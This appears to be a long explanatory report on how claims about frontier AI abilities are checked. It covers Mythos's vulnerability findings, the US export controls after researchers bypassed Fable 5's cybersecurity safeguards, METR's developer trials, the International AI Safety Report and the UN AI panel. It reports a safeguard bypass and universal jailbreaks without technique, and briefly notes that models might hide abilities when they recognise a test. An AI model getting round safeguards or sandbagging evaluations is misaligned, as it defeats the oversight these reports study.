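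Stanislav Fort of AISLE, which sells a competing service, argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the surrounding system matters more than the model. Fort isolated the code containing two vulnerabilities that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to eight small, cheap models. All eight found the first vulnerability, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens (the word fragments that models process). Only one fully worked out the second.

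A reader then asked what happened when the code had already been repaired. Fort ran six models on the repaired code three times each, and they wrongly reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs. Three of the models gave the same answer every time, whether or not the flaw was there, so their success on the original code is weak evidence that they can find flaws. Fort saw this as further evidence that a good system has to check what a model reports, and acknowledged that the tests did not show small models finding and exploiting flaws unaided. Fort also accepted that results of the kind Anthropic described were real, and disputed only whether they required a restricted frontier model.

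Results also vary between projects. In curl, a widely used program for transferring data, Mythos found about twenty bugs, but the maintainers confirmed only one minor vulnerability among them. They later joined an Anthropic scanning programme and wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the findings were so trivial that they might stop taking part. But in October, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced fixes for 22 vulnerabilities in one release, one of them serious enough to bring the release forward. Unless most of these were in new code, the short list from Mythos was incomplete.

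By summer few informed people doubted that Mythos could find large numbers of real flaws in important software. Establishing this took weeks, longer than was needed for the Navier–Stokes proof, and depended on people with access being willing to publish. Sceptics could still reasonably argue that cheaper models in a good system could do much of the same work.

### A government decision on evidence few could see

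In June the US government restricted two Anthropic models over a different question, whether the company's safeguards could keep Mythos's abilities from the public. Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, has safeguards that block most cybersecurity requests. Amazon researchers found a way around some of them. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and then spoke to the Treasury secretary.

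The next day the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the letter gave no specifics and that officials had presented their evidence only verbally.

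The government explained its reasons mostly afterwards. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". He pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's model-testing body, as the office that makes such assessments (S&P Global, 2026). Other departments had not formally reviewed the decision. Kessler didn't say in his answer what the evaluation had found.

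Few outsiders could examine Amazon's report either. Anthropic had shared it privately with Katie Moussouris, a security expert who founded Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. In her firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert to have read it. She thought it described ordinary defensive work, and told Axios, in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), that the response seemed far out of line with the research. Other security professionals signed a letter against the controls without having seen the report. Their knowledge of defensive work was relevant, but they could not judge whether this bypass was dangerous.

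The most useful test was whether Fable 5 had given the researchers anything they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. The researchers had also got Fable 5 to show how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If this is right, the bypass added almost nothing to what an attacker already had. But Anthropic had much to gain from that conclusion, and outsiders could not repeat the comparison without the report.

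The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests. It also agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, as quoted in Johnson's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*.

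These explanations don't make clear whether officials changed their minds about the risk or got the concessions they wanted. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought that of the old ones too, it is unclear what evaluation justified the order. The government's concerns also went beyond this bypass. Herrera and Nolan cite reporting that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, and that Anthropic had damaged trust by adding about 50 organisations to the approved list for Mythos.

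Both sides accepted that Mythos was dangerous in the wrong hands, which Anthropic had been saying since April. They had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. Scoring the first of these would require comparing against other models, as Anthropic did only after the order.

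### Programmers who felt faster than they were

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial to test whether AI made experienced programmers faster. It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for about five years on average. The developers listed 246 tasks that needed doing anyway, most of which took a couple of hours, and METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

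*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (METR, 2025) reported that developers took 19% longer on average to complete tasks with AI than without it. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had cut it by 20%.

Those models are now far behind the frontier, so the slowdown is a poor guide to current tools. Even at the time, it applied to a narrow group of developers, who knew their projects well and so had less to gain from help. Most also had little experience with Cursor. METR itself warned against generalising to other programmers. The more lasting finding is that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI is speeding them up or slowing them down, so enthusiastic testimony from programmers is weak evidence of faster work.

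METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial.

| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

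Both of the newer intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect. METR (2026) also warned in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the newer figures were unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% of those who took part told METR that they had held back tasks they did not want to risk doing without AI. AI would probably have helped most on these tasks, so the trial would have understated its benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have made developers less willing to work without AI.

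Timing tasks had also become difficult. In 2025 developers usually worked on one task at a time, but by 2026 some ran several AI agents at once and did other work while they waited, so it wasn't obvious how many hours to count toward each task. METR thought that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier, but that its data could not show by how much.

This kind of trial gets harder to run as AI improves, because participants must be willing to work without AI when told to. METR's later pilot avoided this problem, but only by comparing two models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.6, with each other.

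### Abilities that leave little to check

People can examine OpenAI's proof and Mozilla's fixes without trusting whoever produced them. Claims that AI made a programmer faster are harder to check, because nobody can tell from the finished code how long the same programmer would have taken without AI. Claims that AI is accelerating a company's research have the same problem, and most of the evidence for them is also confidential.

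Some dangerous abilities may never become safe to demonstrate in public. Mozilla could release its bug reports because it had already fixed the bugs. If a model can help somebody make a biological weapon, there may be no fix that makes the details harmless. In such cases, outsiders will probably have to rely on a summary from a tester they trust, as they did with Mythos before Mozilla published its reports.

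Claims that a model cannot be made to do something are also difficult to settle because a single success would refute them, but no number of failed attempts could prove them. In June, Anthropic pointed out that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. That does not prove the safeguards hold, and Anthropic itself thought it likely that somebody would eventually find universal jailbreaks for the safeguards the industry uses.

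## How does the International AI Safety Report reach an agreed text?

Few governments can test frontier models themselves, and few ministers have time to compare METR's time horizon with Epoch's index. Governments can instead ask a group of experts to weigh the evidence. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has led such a group for about thirty countries since shortly after the first AI Safety Summit in 2023. Its main product, the International AI Safety Report, covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them.

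### From Bletchley to a second report

The British government hosted a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the attending countries, the EU and the UN agreed to support a scientific report on advanced AI. An interim version, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), came out the following May with 75 contributors.

The contributors were open about how much experts disagreed. They reported that some experts thought a slowdown in AI progress "by far most likely", while others thought extremely rapid progress possible or likely. They also jointly declared that they still disagreed with one another on "several questions, minor and major". The interim report had a section headed "Differing views", which neither full report has.

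The first full report, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed in January 2025, and its 96 contributors repeated the joint declaration. Two shorter Key Updates came out that autumn, and the second full report on 3 February 2026. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote only that contributors "differ on some points". The second report still describes experts as divided over the pace of progress, the effect of AI on jobs, and how much AI will speed up its own development, so the change in wording doesn't show that the experts had come closer together.

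### Who writes and who comments

More than 100 experts contributed to the second report, but only about a third of them wrote it. The writers sent early drafts to outside specialists, then sent a combined draft to a panel of government nominees, a group of senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. They incorporated comments "where appropriate". The panel gave "technical feedback only", and Bengio had final responsibility for the text.

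No government can therefore hold up the report by objecting to a sentence. By contrast, governments approve the UN climate panel (IPCC) summaries for policymakers line by line. Bengio's team finished writing the first full report on 5 December 2024 and published it the next month. That schedule would have been very hard to meet if thirty governments had needed to agree on the wording.

The drawback is that the governments have not agreed to the report's findings. A disclaimer states that the second report does not necessarily represent the views of its chair or of the governments that supported it. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote of the "backing of 30 countries" in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, but that backing consisted of supporting the project and nominating people to review it.

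The text gains further authority from the people willing to be associated with it. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, helped write the second report. Arvind Narayanan and Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence, were senior advisers. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, was an informal reviewer. They didn't have to accept every sentence, but they each had a chance to object if the draft misrepresented their side.

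OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft also reviewed the draft. Companies can correct mistakes about their own models, though they have an interest in how the report describes those models. The Chinese developer Zhipu reviewed the first full report, but no Chinese company reviewed the second. Two senior advisers, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, are at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

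The writers also avoid recommending policies, so a government that wants strict rules for frontier models and one that wants none can both welcome the report. For example, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources shared the findings on a web page without committing Australia to anything. The page, *International AI safety report 2026*, also names Australia's panel member and repeats that the report makes no specific policy recommendations.

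This choice leaves policymakers with the hardest question of how much risk should lead them to act. Bengio accepts this, and argued in Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio* that AI was advancing faster than people's ability to manage its risks, which "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers".

The line between evidence and advice isn't perfectly clear, either. Bengio and colleagues call planning for several scenarios "essential" and write that regulators will need to consider frameworks that can cope with rapid changes in the pace of progress. This is policy advice, though so general that hardly anyone would object.

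### How the United States dropped out

Thirty countries nominated panel members for the first full report, including the United States, whose nominee, Saif Khan, worked at the Department of Commerce. For the second report, the abstract of Bengio's *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the number as 29, plus the UN, the OECD and the EU. The two lists are identical except that the United States is missing from the second. The second report uses the phrase "over 30 countries and international organisations" throughout, which is accurate but makes the change easy to overlook.

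The United States seems to have withdrawn late. The Second Key Update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) still listed 30 countries on the panel in November 2025. Bengio confirmed around the launch that American officials had commented on earlier versions of the second report but declined to back the final one. The Commerce Department did not explain the decision. Officials may have objected to the findings, or the withdrawal may have been part of a wider retreat from international agreements, since the United States had left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement in January.

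The withdrawal probably had little effect on the text, because panel members could only comment on it. American academics stayed on the writing team, and the leading American companies reviewed the draft. But the withdrawal still matters because the companies with the strongest models are American, and their government is best placed to act on a shared description of what those models can do. China still has a nominee on the panel, but the final version of the second report, unlike the first full report, did not go through reviewers chosen by both governments.

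### The evidence dilemma

The best-known idea in the series is the **evidence dilemma**. AI systems can change within months, but it takes much longer to find out how they affect people. A government that acts early may be stuck with rules that don't work or do harm, while one that waits for firm evidence may leave people unprotected from harm in the meantime.

AI companies faced a version of this in 2025. Several could not show from their tests that their new models would help a novice make a biological weapon, but they could not rule it out either, so they released the models with additional safeguards. These may prove unnecessary, and they can get in the way of legitimate research, but waiting for the most convincing proof that they were needed would have meant waiting for an attack.

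People with very different expectations can accept that the dilemma exists, because they don't have to agree on which mistake is worse. Someone who expects slow progress will think that waiting does little harm, while someone who expects AI to automate AI research within a few years will think that waiting is reckless. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, described the same problem in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

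The dilemma also shaped what the second report covers. Bengio and colleagues limited it to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, because the evidence is thinnest there. They dropped several subjects that the first full report had covered, including bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects.

The writers also face the dilemma when choosing their sources. In the interim report, they committed to citing only high-quality sources, judged partly by whether a source describes its methods, discusses objections in good faith and has influenced other scientists. These standards make findings easier for opponents to accept, but they tend to favor older ones because a result from last month has rarely had time to have that influence.

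### How the writers word agreement and dispute

The capabilities chapter of the second report contains two short lists. According to the first, "most experts agree" that general-purpose AI can:

- converse fluently in many languages
- write and debug code for narrow, well-defined tasks
- create realistic images and short videos
- solve exam-style maths and science problems at graduate level
- contribute to research, for example by reviewing literature and analysing data.

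The second list gives things that most experts agree AI cannot do:

- carry out projects lasting several days independently
- avoid false statements with very high reliability
- do useful physical work with robots, such as housework
- solve maths and science problems that need novel insight or heavy compositional reasoning, which means combining many steps
- perform as well in languages with much less online text as it does in English.

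These lists are the closest the series comes to a shared baseline. But Bengio and colleagues cite no survey for either, so "most experts" seems to be their own judgment of the field. One item also fits poorly with the rest of the chapter. A page or two later, the chapter describes AI systems that discovered algorithms more efficient than long-standing human designs, which sounds a good deal like novel insight. It notes that such advances often depended on how people combined the models with other software. Bengio and colleagues may have meant that a model could not do this alone, but the list doesn't include that condition.

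When the writers are unsure, they describe a range of possibilities. For progress up to 2030, they use four OECD scenarios, in which it stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They consider all four plausible and report "little expert consensus on which trajectory is most likely".

When experts dispute a point, the report usually states that "experts disagree", then describes what some think and what others think. Each side can find its view in the text, and nobody has to defend that view by name. However, the wording would be the same whether experts were evenly split or 95% were on one side.

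In one case the chapter gives figures, from METR's pilot study on whether AI progress would speed up threefold. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median probability of 20%, and superforecasters gave 8%. A reader learns more from these figures than from another "experts disagree", because both groups thought the acceleration unlikely but neither dismissed it.

### Good at olympiads, bad at counting

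The International AI Safety Report describes AI's abilities as "jagged", meaning a system can do very well on hard tasks and fail at easier ones. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Yet models often miscounted the objects in a picture. Adding irrelevant information to a maths problem could make them much less accurate, and a pop-up advertisement could derail an agent's entire task.

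This is partly because companies train models heavily on problems with checkable answers, which most everyday work doesn't have. The training data is also uneven because most of it comes from Western sources. In one study, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday life in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia.

"Jagged" describes the evidence well, and it is also convenient in a text that people with opposing views have to share. An enthusiast can cite the gold medal, a sceptic can cite the pop-up advertisement, and both will be quoting the same chapter accurately. But readers can't tell from the word which weaknesses matter for a particular job, or whether the weaknesses are shrinking, because AI could improve enormously and still be jagged.

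### How long the text stayed current

The second report draws on evidence published before December 2025. The table compares five of its statements about capabilities with later results.

| Statement in February 2026 | Later position | How well it has lasted |
|---|---|---|
| The best systems succeed half the time at software tasks of just over two hours | METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes in January 2026 | Out of date when published |
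| AI cannot solve maths and science problems that need novel insight | OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 | Overtaken in mathematics after seven months |
| AI cannot independently carry out projects lasting several days | METR found in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra could complete software tasks that take a person about a working week | Overtaken for well-specified software, but not for messier work |
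| Experts see an even chance of 55% on FrontierMath by 2027 and 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 | Both levels passed, the second more than three years early |
| AI cannot do useful work with robots, such as housework | Google DeepMind announced in November 2026 that a humanoid robot had packed car parts at Mercedes-Benz with 96% success | Still mostly right about housework, since a production line is far more predictable than a home |

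The comparison on FrontierMath is approximate because the forecast covered the benchmark's undergraduate-level problems, and the later score may cover a different selection. The forecast would still be wrong unless the two sets of problems were very different.

Several of these statements were probably fair descriptions of AI in late 2025, even though a model from 2026 can do more. But the second report was still the newest full one when AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and an official who consulted it that month would have read that AI could not solve problems of this kind.

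The FrontierMath forecast and the two-hour figure are harder to excuse. The second report came out only about two months after its cut-off for evidence, so slow publication was a small part of the problem. The report also relied on studies that were already some months old. Its estimate that task lengths double every seven months came from METR's original 2025 study, although they had been growing faster than that since 2024.

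All the outdated statements in the table understated what AI could do or would soon do. "Common Ground" had also understated AI's abilities, so the report's much larger group of authors and reviewers did not prevent the mistake.

Older editions are still useful as a record of how quickly expert opinion changed. The May 2024 edition found no substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated cybersecurity tasks. The February 2026 edition, published two months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, reported that an AI agent had identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software in one competition, and that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in their attacks.

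### Attempts to keep up

In January 2025, Bengio's team first tried to deal with the delay. After the experts had finished writing the first full report, OpenAI released early test results for its model o3, which scored far higher than earlier models on several difficult benchmarks. Bengio added a chair's note to the front of the report. He wrote that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including himself, had until recently thought out of reach. He also asked readers to bear in mind that AI had improved since the experts wrote their risk assessments.

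The note was quick to produce because it needed only Bengio, who had final responsibility for the text. Its evidence was weaker than that in the chapters because he was relying on a company's early results for o3, an unreleased model. He acknowledged that there was no public information about what o3 could do outside tests.

Bengio presented the Key Updates as a way to give decision-makers timely information before the next full report, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*. In the foreword to the first update, in October 2025, he wrote that AI was "moving too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace" (Bengio, 2025). That update covered capabilities and their implications for risk, and the second, a month later, covered safeguards and risk management.

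In their October article, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl gave some of the reasons for the first update. During 2025, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to 25%. They also cited the number of previously unknown software vulnerabilities that models had found, which rose from 7 for GPT-4.1 to 22 for GPT-5. That increase gave little reason to expect the 271 Firefox bugs that Mythos Preview found six months later, though the two figures are not directly comparable.

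Updates every few months would have caught most of the changes in the table, but would still have been too slow for some. Bengio and colleagues concede that reviews like theirs are "static snapshots in a rapidly moving field", and that nobody maintains a single, comprehensive summary of AI's capabilities. Epoch can update its index much faster, but the index doesn't cover what experts dispute, and no panel of government nominees has reviewed it.

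### Objections to its focus and authorship

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the first full report, objects that the report's treatment of risk mitigation is mainly technical. It draws on system safety, a field that studies how accidents arise from the way people, organisations and machines work together. On this view, a reliable component can still be part of an unsafe system. For example, a model that is right 99% of the time could make a hospital more dangerous if doctors stopped checking its answers.

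The second report partly meets this objection. It renames the chapter "Technical approaches to risk management" to "Risk management", and adds sections on institutional challenges and on making society more resilient. But it also drops bias, privacy and copyright, a loss for people who wanted more attention to AI's present social harms. Bengio argues that a narrower report can go deeper and avoids duplicating the UN panel's work.

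Other governments may have different priorities. In a foreword to the second report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw tied AI safety to inclusion and to fair access to data and computing power. The report acknowledges that AI has large benefits but does not try to assess them comprehensively, so a minister who mainly wants to know whether AI could improve schools or farms will find only part of the answer there.

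The authorship is also less international than the list of nominating countries, since almost all the writers' listed institutions are in Europe or North America. Nominees from countries such as Kenya, Indonesia and Chile could comment on the draft, but the writers decided what to do with their comments. The United Kingdom has a particularly large role. It commissioned the second report, and IISD, a think tank on sustainable development, notes that the secretariat is within UK AISI, which also tests frontier models. Bengio has written that the British government agreed to give the scientists complete independence.

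Finally, a reader might distrust the chair. Bengio is one of the best-known people warning that AI could cause a catastrophe, and he founded LawZero, an AI safety organisation. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, has dismissed fears of an existential threat as nonsense. Bengio tries to keep his roles separate, and told Transformer when he was speaking as a researcher and not as chair. The capabilities chapter should reassure sceptics more, because its outdated statements understated what AI could do. If Bengio's fears had led the writers to exaggerate, those statements should have overstated it.

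## Why was the UN's scientific panel on AI contested?

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI to serve all 193 member states, far more than the roughly thirty governments that support the International AI Safety Report. The US government objected before the panel had written anything, because it thought the UN was overreaching. When the panel's first report came out in July 2026, a group of researchers complained that readers could not tell where the 40 experts who wrote it disagreed.

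### A panel that writes its own reports

*Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the UN General Assembly's resolution 79/325, founded the Panel. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, so they do not represent their governments or employers. No more than two can share a nationality or an affiliation. Each year they must summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts in a report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They present it at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments and others that the resolution also created.

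The Panel's members write the reports themselves, and no government edits them. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the findings are not subject to UN review or approval. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join, and the Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, from 37 countries, for the Assembly to appoint. The authorship is far more international than that of the International AI Safety Report, whose writers mostly work in Europe and North America. The members elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, who also leads that report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

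The *Preliminary Report* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) describes the panel's mandate as documenting "scientific evidence, consensus and disagreements". The resolution does not mention disagreements; the panel added that task itself. Critics later judged the panel against this description of its mandate.

The Panel is not allowed to examine military uses of AI. This restriction limits its account of AI's uses more than its account of AI's abilities, since a model that can find flaws in software has the same ability whether an army or a criminal runs it. Bengio told the General Assembly in June 2026 that the members had left out military applications but covered criminal and terrorist ones, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026).

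### The United States votes no

The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on approving the list of 40 names. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that 117 states voted in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. Russia, China and America's European allies all voted in favour.

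The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) also quotes her saying that "AI governance is not a matter for the UN to dictate".

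The Panel had not yet met, so these objections were to the UN's role rather than to any finding about AI. Two Americans sit on the Panel despite the objections, the computer scientist Vipin Kumar and the linguist Martha Palmer. The US government cannot withdraw them because they do not represent it.

The Panel has no power to regulate anything, so the American objection is wrong if taken literally. But the resolution connects the science to negotiations. The Panel reports to the Global Dialogue, and the co-chairs of the second Dialogue must hold talks between governments on priorities for international AI governance. In its first report, the Panel also strays into advice. Its members call a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular discussions between AI developers, governments and scientists, and suggest that a Global Fund on AI, which the Secretary-General has proposed, may help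 poorer countries. American officials could cite both passages as evidence that the UN wants a larger role.

Two other countries raised narrower concerns at the February meeting. Ukraine abstained because it objected to Russia's nominee, alleging that the expert's links to Russian state institutions created a conflict of interest. The British delegate urged the Panel's members to agree on and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion. In June, Britain was still asking whether the Panel would publish its methods.

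### What the members found that AI can do

The Panel first met on 3 March and published its report on 1 July. In between, it met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. Ressa told the Assembly that the members had roughly a month to debate the text. They called the report preliminary, and the United Nations (2026) announced that the first comprehensive report would follow in 2027.

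The members say current AI can converse fluently, write working computer code, reason at an expert level in mathematics and science, analyze data on a large scale, and produce images, audio and video. They list weaknesses in reliability, factual accuracy, physical tasks, complex projects with many steps, and many languages and cultures. They illustrate the language problem with Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation into or out of Tigrinya has mistranslated smallpox as syphilis and "intravenous antibiotics" as "intravenous insecticides".

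Three benchmarks open the evidence on progress:

- On Humanity's Last Exam, the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months.
- On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, it rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95%.
- On FrontierMath, it rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026.

All three consist of questions with set answers. They show that models can solve very hard problems but reveal little about whether an AI agent can carry out a project. For agents, the members cite RE-Bench, where AI outperformed human researchers on two-hour tasks but did less well on eight-hour ones. They add that models have improved since and that readers should treat the result as "a floor, not a ceiling".

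The Panel took its main chart of capabilities over time from a single Epoch web page. The chart combines the Epoch Capabilities Index with METR's time horizons, neither of which belongs to a government or the UN. It shows the acceleration since 2024 that Epoch had reported, with the doubling time for task length falling from 6.6 months to 4.6.

This chart was already out of date. Epoch's analysis covered models released up to December 2025, and the scale for METR's time horizons is marked only up to four hours. By March 2026, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. A minister who looked at the chart in July would have underestimated the length of the software tasks AI could finish, and would not have learned that METR's measurements had become unreliable for the best models.

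The written findings have held up better. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem ten weeks after the Panel's report came out, and the report had not ruled out such a result. The International AI Safety Report, by contrast, had listed problems needing novel insight among the things AI could not do. But the Panel's wording still holds partly because it is vaguer. "Expert-level reasoning" describes both a model that passes a graduate exam and one that proves a famous theorem, so the phrase does little to help an official tell them apart.

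### Why tests fall behind models

The Panel argues that AI is advancing faster than people can measure it. The first reason it gives is that companies know far more about their own models than anyone else does. Companies design most of the safety tests, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share. The Panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which independent bodies assess. Its other reasons include contamination, saturation and evaluation awareness.

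Deception makes this worse, because a model that recognises a test could hide a dangerous ability, whether or not someone instructed it to. AI agents are also harder to test than chatbots, because they use tools over long tasks and may interact with other agents. Testing each agent alone would not reveal whether two of them collude or interfere with each other.

The members describe three partial remedies. Testers can build environments where a model must carry out a task, though these cost more than a quiz. Researchers can study a model's internal workings, for example by training a second program to judge from them whether the model is being honest, but outsiders need deeper access to do this with a company's closed model. Measurement can also continue after release, through incident reports and data on how people use the model. The members also want testers to assess the whole deployed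 system, including its tools and users, not just the model.

By that standard, the benchmarks at the front of the report are poor evidence. One, GPQA Diamond, is nearly saturated at 95%, and all three test a model's answers to questions. The members probably had little choice, because few tests of whole systems have results going back several years. But they could have explained how the weaknesses they describe apply to the scores they chose.

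### Forty members and no recorded dissent

A week after the report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the Panel had not established its independence. They do not oppose a UN panel, and Virginia Dignum served on the advisory body that proposed the Panel.

Tucker and colleagues think the report smooths over disagreements that 40 experts from different fields must have had, and that showing those disagreements would be much of the Panel's value. The report's disclaimer claims "broad consensus" and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point. It then describes the members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "not unanimous". The report doesn't identify any point on which a member objected, or say how many members did.

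The co-chairs had given their answer to the General Assembly in June, before publication. Bengio explained that the members had considered what would happen if one of them objected to a conclusion so strongly that it held up everything else. They agreed that each member would read the finished text and decide whether to sign off, and that the report would state any refusal at the end, so no single member could veto what most of the others thought. No member refused to sign off.

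This rule is sensible, but it reveals only very strong dissent. A member who accepts most of the report but rejects three sentences would probably still sign. Ressa told the Assembly that members could register that they couldn't support a particular wording, and that "dissent stays visible". Readers can't see that dissent, although the other members may have.

Ressa also called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. This implies that the members who lost arguments were mostly more worried than the text suggests. But some may have been less worried, since she said the main debate was between risks and opportunities, with members from developing countries pressing for the opportunities. Without a record, outsiders can't check which way the compromises went.

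The charge that the report smooths over disagreement is unfair to its economics chapter, which presents conflicting evidence. The chapter cites a study in which employment fell by about 15% among young American workers in jobs exposed to AI, alongside Danish data showing almost no effect. Its economic forecasts range from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a tenfold rise in output.

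The criticism is fair when applied to the chapter on AI's capabilities, where the members write that the field is moving towards "self-improving systems" as if this were settled, and give "exponential acceleration" as the long-term path. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, would reject this view. Even Bengio told the Assembly that progress could stop or continue at its current rate, and that no one can predict the future. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chaired, presented four scenarios and reported little agreement on which was most likely.

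Tucker and colleagues are also right that the Panel has not stated what counts as consensus. Bengio came closest to giving a threshold when he remarked that the members sometimes wrote about matters on which "a sufficient majority" agreed. That phrase could mean anything from 21 members to 39.

### Evidence from the companies

The panel's members warn that companies largely test their own models, and Tucker and colleagues object that the report then relies on evidence from companies and organisations close to those companies. One of their examples, METR's doubling time for task lengths, is weak because METR doesn't sell models and outsiders have reanalysed its data. The objection is slightly stronger for Epoch, since Google DeepMind funded the work behind its index.

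The report's page on cybersecurity supports the objection much better. The members describe how Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine with two malformed packets. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. On CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether agents can reproduce known vulnerabilities, the best score had risen from 22.6% to 83.1% in a year.

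The page cites Anthropic's own announcement and Mozilla's account of its work on Firefox as sources for what Mythos can do. It does not mention that UK AISI had tested the model, or that the test network had no defenders. Including these two facts would have given readers an independent result and an important limit on what it showed.

Leaving out company evidence would have been worse, because it is the only evidence about some unreleased models. The Panel could instead label each result with who produced it and whether anyone else had repeated it. Readers would then see that the Firefox bugs are better supported than most of what Anthropic reported.

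### Who pays, and who has interests?

The resolution requires members to disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, both at nomination and throughout their term. This is stricter than a June 2025 draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), which only encouraged disclosure. But the final text doesn't require anyone to publish the disclosures, and the report lists members only by name and country.

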